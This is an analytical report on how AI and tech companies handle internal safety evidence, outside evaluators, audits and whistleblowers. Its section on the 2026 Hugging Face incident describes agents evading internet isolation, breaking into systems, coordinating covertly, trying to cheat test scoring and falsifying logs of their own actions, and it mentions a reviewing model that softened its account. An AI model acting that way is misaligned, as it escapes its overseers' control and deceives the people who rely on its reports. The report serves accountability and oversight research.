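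The settlement limits users under 18 to two hours a day by default and blocks them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from these users and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters for under-18s. Meta's staff had raised the harm from those filters years earlier.

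Some critics think the settlement leaves too much in place. Arturo Béjar, who used to work on child safety at Meta and testified at the trial, said it addressed serious problems without solving them. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that it does not cover infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading new posts. Others objected that it relies too heavily on parents.

Individuals and school districts are still suing Meta. Florida refused to join the settlement, and its attorney general called the amount "weak", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*. Including a separate agreement with Texas, Meta may have to pay about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

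### The incentive not to study harms

The Meta cases show why a company might decide not to study a harm at all. Suppose a researcher writes that a feature is making some teenagers ill. The document is evidence that the company acted responsibly if it fixes the feature, but plaintiffs can use it against the company if it doesn't. A competitor that never studied its equally harmful feature has no such document that could leak. Research therefore creates the most legal risk when executives don't expect to act on it.

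When Brian Schwalb, the District of Columbia's attorney general, announced the settlement, he said that Meta had called its products safe when "its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", News From The States reported. From the public's point of view, the research should be used this way, but a lawyer at another company could read his statement as a warning against paying for such research.

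One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees had already noticed this worry in 2023, saying that companies were sometimes unsure whether responsible AI work might itself create risk. The four documents in the District of Columbia case are stronger evidence, because Meta did not dispute the contents of the messages. They show lawyers advising researchers to limit their work because of lawsuits, but not how much research Meta abandoned as a result or whether other companies reacted the same way.

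Hiding research also carries risks. The New Mexico jury held Meta responsible partly for concealing what it knew, and in the District of Columbia the lawyers' advice itself became evidence. A company deciding whether to suppress a finding has to consider that someone may later reveal both the finding and the decision to suppress it.

Making all legal advice about research public would not solve the problem. Privilege exists partly so that lawyers can tell clients frankly to stop doing something wrong. A safety researcher may need a lawyer to warn executives that a harm is illegal, and the lawyer may be less blunt if a court could later publish the warning. Requiring companies to test for specific harms would address the problem more directly, because they could no longer protect themselves by choosing not to look.

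### When exposure brings resources

Exposure can also strengthen the work of internal staff. Yahoo gave its privacy staff more money and power after the Shi Tao scandal, and OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process after it had to withdraw a ChatGPT update. In both cases the public had learned about something the company did, so the obvious response was to hire people or add checks to prevent a repeat. At Meta in 2021, the company's own research caused the embarrassment, so one way to prevent a repeat was to do less research.

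Whether outsiders can measure the harm also matters. Twitter's users had already shown examples of biased cropping, so the company gained little by not studying it and could at least find out how large the bias was. The same was true of face-analysis software after Gender Shades. Harms to teenagers on Instagram are harder to study from outside because researchers need to know what each teenager saw, for how long, and what happened afterwards, and Meta holds much of that information. A company that holds such data can do more to keep a harm unknown by not studying it.

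The 2026 settlement may improve access to that information. Meta says it will "establish an independent social media research foundation", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The foundation could pay for work that Meta's own researchers might have trouble getting approved, but it will be of limited use unless its researchers can get Meta's data and publish what they find.

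The settlement also provides for an independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of attorneys general must both approve. The auditor can examine raw data and internal documents, question staff and report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, although the auditor's recommendations are not binding. This gives Meta's safety staff someone outside the company who can see their evidence and put pressure on their managers.

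Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, a social media safety nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Staff may write more frankly if they do not expect to be quoted in the press, and executives have less reason to stop them. But parents and outside researchers will probably not see the data, so they will have to trust the auditor and the states to notice if Meta's protections are not working.

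## Sharing information with third-party evaluators

Meta agreed to let an auditor read its internal documents as part of a lawsuit settlement, but most outsiders who look inside an AI company see only what the company chooses to show them. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or investigates incidents with access the company grants. It can study unreleased models and internal incident records, which the Gender Shades auditors never saw. In return, it accepts limits on what it may examine and publish. It also relies on employees to find the right data and explain it, and the company may later decide that an employee shared too much.

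### How the arrangement works

OpenAI described its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI then gives them access suited to the question, usually to a model intended for release. Some also get the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works, or a version without safeguards. The evaluators run their own tests and draft a report. OpenAI checks the draft for confidential information and factual errors, and has to approve it before publication. It offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

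The contract extracts that OpenAI published with these terms give it a lot of control over what evaluators can disclose. One treats anything an evaluator produces with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Another lets researchers publish results without approval if they come from a version already available to the public. An evaluator who finds a danger before release therefore needs OpenAI's permission to warn anyone until the public can already use the model.

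Evaluators report their findings to the staff who can act on them. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the most harm a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI changed the method in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others.

An evaluator also needs a contact inside the company who knows which records exist, how colleagues collected them and who should hear about a finding. OpenAI's published terms bind the evaluator but don't specify how much this contact may tell the evaluator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

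### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, with weaker safeguards than in its products. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company identified its own agents as the source after a security alert on July 19, and announced its involvement two days later. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

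METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was then proposing a standard way to handle such events, in which companies would log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR ideally wanted independent researchers to carry out these investigations, or at least review them. On July 29 METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted it at OpenAI's offices.

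They agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to its security, the quality of its own investigation and its planned fixes.

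OpenAI had planned a two-day visit by METR. It first provided about 285 transcripts, which are records of everything an agent did and reasoned during a task. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so METR could learn little from them about agents that stayed out of the attack. METR pointed out gaps in its drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used an unauthorised message board, some of which were already in the first set. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the broader data greatly strengthened the work. Until the third visit, for example, the team had misunderstood a name that appeared throughout the messages.

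| Subject | What METR had | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | More than 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated in a few other places |
| Agents' reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity |
| The main model | No access | OpenAI said its own researchers had none either |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | METR had to ask them for any further data |
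| Money | About $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models | METR took no payment |
| Publication | A public report | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms |

METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning suggested that most were more interested in finding clues to how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could cheat, than in stealing the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR also found agents experimenting on a small scale with falsifying the records of their own actions. Summarizing the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

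The finding about motives is less certain than the counts. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. That model had taken part in the incident, although Greenblatt's evidence suggests it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. METR caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. METR also had no access to the main model, so the team could not rerun it under different conditions to see what would have changed its behaviour.

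### What OpenAI reported and changed

OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26, the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it.

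OpenAI disclosed that one of its own teams had noticed part of the problem in late May, when it saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The security team accidentally wiped the board while rebuilding the software, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had made a new board.

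People inside OpenAI had seen a warning sign, but it did not reach the people deciding whether to continue. Staff at other companies had described this kind of failure in interviews. OpenAI said that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signs. METR had not investigated who knew what, so the public has only OpenAI's account.

OpenAI also had software that monitored models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the system would have worked, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

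OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After a severe alert, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also said it was writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It had paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

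The new rules give on-call staff the authority to stop work first and argue about it afterwards, which most specialists in the interview studies lacked. METR's agreement did not let it assess any of these fixes, so it deserves no credit for them and cannot vouch for them.

### How independent the investigation was

Some readers thought the arrangement favoured OpenAI. In the comments on the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why nobody had investigated the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period METR covered. Another argued that no other industry would call a report independent if the company could delete passages from it and decide whether to invite the same investigators next time. This commenter wanted investigators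 to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the government agency that investigates plane crashes, and a law to require it after serious incidents.

METR partly agreed, writing in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had influenced its judgement while it drafted the report and negotiated redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the fuller private report METR gave the company contained more than a hundred.

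METR did get some protection. Its report opens with a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR had negotiated the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, so readers could see which subjects the company had kept out. OpenAI also responded to criticism of its data by providing more, which a company interested only in good publicity might have avoided. The report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but not of whether OpenAI's managers had handled the earlier warnings well, because the agreement left that question to OpenAI.

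### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's technical contact for METR was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around October 1, about five weeks after the reports came out. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, and OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

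A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They said that the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood, they wrote, and METR's trust depended on close communication with him.

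Each of them also gave an individual account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to promise not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

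Wang's case did not involve an outside evaluator. She said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department had not removed it when she asked. She had opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

In the letter, the three also responded to rumours. They denied leaking information for an article in The Information about a supposed new kind of model that would be harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their own work. They had heard talk of a memo at board level, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

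They made three recommendations. OpenAI should keep its promise to let outside auditors work within the company, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. It should avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor. It should also reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules on how they may work with outside safety organisations.

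OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, but did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

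On October 23, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still reported the same disagreement. OpenAI had not yet publicly given specific reasons, so outsiders could not compare its findings with the letter.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree most sharply about the rules: OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas the researchers say the company was still writing the ones that mattered. The text of the policies on the day Korbak sent a particular message to METR, along with any approval he had received, would largely settle his case. He may have shared something he should not have, even if talking to METR was his job. It is also possible that managers applied a vague rule harshly to someone they found inconvenient. Companies often have legal reasons not to discuss why they dismissed someone, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence either way.

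Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make the next investigation harder. In its report, METR thanks OpenAI's researchers for being forthcoming. But an employee who saw Korbak lose his job and does not know what he did wrong may give an evaluator shorter answers or refer the evaluator to a lawyer. The evaluator would have no way of knowing what the employee left out.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

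Google had a similar dispute over a research paper. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-author of the Gender Shades study, and Margaret Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the large language models that Google and other companies were building. They argued that training these models uses a great deal of energy, that the text they are trained on is too large to check properly for prejudice, and that people may mistake the models' fluent writing for understanding.

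Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She asked Google to tell her who had objected and why, among other conditions, and said that if it did not meet them she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent a group of colleagues an email criticising how the company treated women and minorities. In December 2020 Google told her it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

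Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru and her co-authors had given internal reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters at Google replied that reviewers often approved papers at short notice. If so, Google did not usually enforce the rule she broke, and her colleagues could not tell when it would.

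Google suspended Mitchell's access to its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. The company said she had violated its security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. News reports said she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had mistreated Gebru. Both accounts could be true, because copying files to document a wrong may still break a legitimate security rule.

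More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting against Gebru's removal, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff that her departure had led some of them to question their place at the company. Google held an internal inquiry but did not publish its findings. In February 2021 it promised new procedures for sensitive departures, more staff working on employee retention, and performance reviews for senior executives that considered diversity goals. It put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of its responsible AI research. It also said it would make its review of research papers clearer, but none of these changes gave researchers a right to publish when managers objected.

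"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Anyone could then read it and decide whether Dean's criticisms justified holding it back. Outsiders cannot read Korbak's messages to METR and make a similar judgment. OpenAI's critics are also defending a working relationship that they cannot observe, rather than a finished piece of work as Google's critics were.

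### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to restrict what evaluators and staff share. A full account of how agents broke into Hugging Face would help criminals repeat the attack, at least until engineers fixed every flaw. The records could also contain passwords or private data of people who had nothing to do with the tests. Some evaluators work with versions of a model that will answer even harmful requests, so a careless evaluator could leak a dangerous tool.

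Evaluators can also lose control of the models they are testing. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside organisations' security tests, including one run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. This risk makes strict security conditions for evaluators reasonable, but it does not justify secrecy about what they find.

Trade secrets are a harder case. METR withheld some numbers and paraphrased many passages of the agents' reasoning because OpenAI considered them intellectual property. Such material might show a rival how OpenAI trains its models. If companies could not protect it, they would probably let evaluators see less. But a company can also call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, and readers cannot check what it has removed.

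An evaluator who has seen the redacted material can judge whether removing it affects the conclusions, and METR gives readers its judgment in a statement on redactions. This lets the company keep the material confidential while readers learn whether the redactions should concern them. The method only works if the evaluator can withstand the consequences of saying that something important is missing.

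Confidentiality may also make staff more frank with an evaluator, as it may with Meta's auditor. But employees need to know in advance what is confidential and from whom, because an evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement may need to see information that would be harmful if made public.

### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the 2021 survey of who influences AI companies, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that developers of the most capable AI models should have a team that checks whether their risk management works. The team would report directly to the board of directors rather than to the executives whose work it examines. It could also receive concerns from employees who do not trust their managers to pass them on. Many banks and large companies already have such teams.

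At OpenAI, such a team could have asked why the observation in late May never reached the people handling the incident on July 5. It could have read every internal message on the subject without a non-disclosure agreement or any risk to trade secrets. It could have reviewed the evidence against Korbak, Wang and Balesni before the company dismissed them, and checked whether managers had treated other employees the same way.

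Internal auditors are still employees, however. The board may ignore them, or executives may give them too little information and too few staff. Schuett acknowledged that an internal audit team might add little if the company did not take it seriously. The public would also usually not see the team's reports, so it would be of little use unless the board wanted to know about problems.

### Independent audits and the White House accord

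Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed stronger outside checks in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would have secure access to a company's unpublished information and use it to verify the company's claims about safety and security. They would examine how the company works as well as how its models behave. An audit like this would have covered what METR's agreement left out, including OpenAI's safeguards and its response to early warnings.

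The US government has endorsed outside audits of AI companies without requiring them. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House that covered internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the audits were to be both internal and external (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

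OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after signing the accord. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) uses the timing to argue against voluntary oversight. One of the accord's four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it "a great idea" to give evaluators "employee-like access". According to the article, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

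People who help AI whistleblowers or have worked inside a leading AI company wrote the article, and they relied on the dismissed researchers for much of their account of why the dismissals happened. The timing alone does not show that OpenAI was breaking its promise, since a company can welcome evaluators and still dismiss someone who broke its rules.

Their argument about disclosure does not depend on who is right about the dismissals. They pointed out that OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI says it had not yet discovered that its own agents were responsible. But they also cited another incident that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". An evaluator cannot ask to investigate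 an incident it has never heard of, so METR's proposal to log every incident would help only if someone outside the company could read the log.

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A legal requirement like this would stop a company from ending the arrangement when it became uncomfortable, but the audit's value would still depend on its scope. For example, OpenAI could satisfy a requirement for "an independent investigation" with one that covered seven questions about agents but none about managers.

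### Written rules for staff

Clear rules on what employees may share would be cheaper than an audit, and a company could introduce them without waiting for a law. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for such rules "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI says its policies are already clear, and if they are, it should find this request easy to accept.

The rules would have to name the people who can approve a disclosure and require an answer within hours to be useful during an investigation. Evaluators often discover what they need only after they have started, as METR did when its first set of transcripts proved too narrow. If the contact has to wait a week for permission, the visit may be over by then. The rules could also say that employees would not lose their jobs over a disclosure that was approved in writing or a mistake they promptly reported.

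Detailed rules would also help the company, because it could show exactly which rule an employee had broken. But a company could write the rules so narrowly that staff may answer only the questions in the agreement. An employee who noticed that METR was missing something important would then have to keep quiet. Evaluators could reduce this risk by asking to see the rules before they agree to an investigation, and by publishing them with the other terms.

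## When staff take a concern to the press, the public or government

An employee whose managers will not act on a concern can drop it or take it to someone those managers do not control. Inside the company, that is usually the board or a hotline. Outside, it can be a regulator, a journalist, or the public, through a joint letter. The employee can also resign, with or without saying why.

### The choices after a refusal

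| Route | Protection in the United States | What it can cost the employee | Who has to take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board or internal hotline | Company policy, and state law for some reports of serious danger | Colleagues may guess who complained | A director who does not depend on the managers involved |
| Regulator | The strongest, if the employee reports suspected law-breaking | Possibly years of legal dispute | An official with the power and staff to investigate |
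| Journalist | Very little if the employer identifies the source | The job, and perhaps a lawsuit over confidential documents | An editor, then readers with influence over the company |
| Joint letter | Labour law covers some group action over working conditions, though not by managers | A public record of dissent, and a compromise over wording | Reporters and lawmakers |
| Resignation | No job left to lose, but an exit agreement may still apply | Salary, future shares and access to evidence | A journalist, a legislator or a new employer |

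Much of the conduct that worries AI safety staff is legal, so they have less protection if they go to a regulator. An engineer who thinks a model is being released too early may have no offence to report, and an official who agrees may have no power to stop the release.

A journalist can publish a story within days, even if the company broke no law. But readers have trouble assessing an anonymous source, and the company can reply that the source misunderstood. A letter with hundreds of signatures makes it harder for the company to single out any one employee. Even so, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that some of the Google and OpenAI employees who signed a letter about military AI in February 2026 withheld their names.

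People who resign can speak about what they saw, but they no longer see what happens inside the company. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI lost an internal critic who knew its systems, and he went on to do research at Anthropic, a competitor.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

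In the week Leike left, it emerged that OpenAI had been making it very expensive for former staff to criticise the company. OpenAI paid many employees partly in units that gave them a share of its future profits. They could sell the units only when OpenAI organised a sale. Under the paperwork they signed on joining, they would lose their units, including those they had already earned, unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving.

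A general release normally means giving up legal claims. The one OpenAI gave departing staff also banned them from ever criticising the company and from telling anyone about the ban, so those who signed could not warn colleagues who would later face the same choice. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the sales, leaving them with units they could not turn into cash.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. He was prepared to lose equity he valued at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Because he had not signed, he was free to talk. On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements on the news site Vox.

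The story caused turmoil inside OpenAI, Piper later reported. Most disputes about AI safety require technical judgement, and colleagues can reasonably disagree, but anyone at the company who held units could see that these terms applied to them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. He also said the company had begun correcting its exit paperwork about a month earlier. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and carried Altman's signature. The signature showed that the terms had reached the company's leadership, though it does not prove that he had read the clause.

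On May 23, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their earned units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the ban on criticism unless they and the company had each promised not to criticise the other. It also said it was removing the ban from its standard exit documents. In June it let former staff sell their units on the same terms as current staff, CNBC reported.

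Current employees learned facts from Piper's reporting that the secrecy clause had hidden from them. OpenAI needed those employees to stay, so their anger gave executives a reason to act quickly. If Altman was right that the correction had already begun, the publicity may only have made it faster and broader, but outsiders cannot check when the work started.

Less than two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for much more in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They wanted companies to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after those routes had failed. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline, but made no promise about staff going public. In July The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the US financial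 regulator to investigate whether OpenAI's earlier agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In late 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator in his own time, though he did not work on it. He found what he believed was a way round the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it. Microsoft told him to report the problem to OpenAI, and he says OpenAI never answered. In December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's legal department told him, through his manager, to delete the letter. He deleted it, and says he never received the explanation he was promised.

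The following month, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, and reporters linked them to a Microsoft tool. Jones then wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters. Microsoft and OpenAI said they had investigated his report and found that his technique did not bypass their safeguards.

Jones kept testing, and on March 6, 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the head of the FTC. He said he had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool, now called Copilot Designer, until it had better safeguards. Failing that, he wanted Microsoft to warn users and to stop rating the Android app as suitable for everyone. CNBC published his account the same day and ran its own tests. The prompt "pro-choice" produced violent cartoons with demons, and "car accident" produced sexualised women beside wrecked cars.

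Jones's letters had left Microsoft room to dispute whether a technical trick defeated its safeguards, but anyone could check these tests by typing two ordinary words. Within two days, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked "pro-choice" and some other prompts, and had begun warning users that repeated violations could lead to suspension. Microsoft said it was continually adjusting its controls. However, "car accident" still produced violent images, and the tool stayed online.

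Microsoft had fixed some of the examples in the news story, but this is weaker than fixing the tool, because a list of banned phrases doesn't block new ones. Jones had also told CNBC that the complaints team had too few staff to investigate everything and dealt only with the worst cases. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to say more.

### What whistleblower law covers

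California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees of AI companies a legal right to report danger. It covers employees of companies that train the largest models, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This is roughly a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. The employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority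 to investigate or correct the problem.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter. In court, an employee must show that the report contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

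SB 53 would have done little for the people in the two 2024 cases. Jones did not work on safety incidents, and offensive pictures are unlikely to meet the law's threshold of injuring 50 people. SB 53 now bars OpenAI from using an exit agreement to stop a safety researcher from warning the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but it does not protect public criticism or conversations with journalists. An older California law protects any employee who reports to the government, but only when the report is about suspected law-breaking.

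In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of security weaknesses and of substantial dangers to public safety, including those short of catastrophe. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. The wider push for federal AI legislation has produced little so far. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the chief executive of Anthropic called for more oversight in September 2026.

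### The July 2026 petition

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it.

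The petition's signers asked only that the US government back international work on tools and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not say what should trigger a slowdown or who should enforce it.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, which shows where the signers worked. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, of the share of each company's workforce that had signed by that evening.

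| Employer | Signers on July 28 | Share of all signers | Estimated share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% | No estimate |

The estimate for Google is too high because it compares signers from the whole company with the staff of Google DeepMind alone. In all, 267 people signed anonymously. They still had to prove where they worked, with a company email address or a document such as a staff badge, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Willison noted that the total number of signers had reached 1,324 by early August.

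The petition had support from company leaders as well as staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Staff who wanted their employer to slow down on its own had to settle for a text that their employer could support.

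Other companies were less supportive. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and Google had not replied a day later. On the day the petition appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, whose chief scientist had signed it, published a newspaper article criticising people who talk about AI in terms of doom. He argued that it was dangerous to think AI could be safe only if power over it was highly concentrated.

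Some critics thought the petition asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extreme danger, complained that its cautious wording hid how bad some signers expected things to get. Thezvi agreed that the text was soft but thought a much stronger one would not have attracted so many senior signers. The response to a 2023 letter supports that view. More than 30,000 people, mostly outside the leading companies, signed its call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no company paused.

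Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). President Trump rejected the idea. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he saw AI as a contest with China, and Congress was divided and inactive. The government's main response was the voluntary accord of September 29, which left the companies to check themselves.

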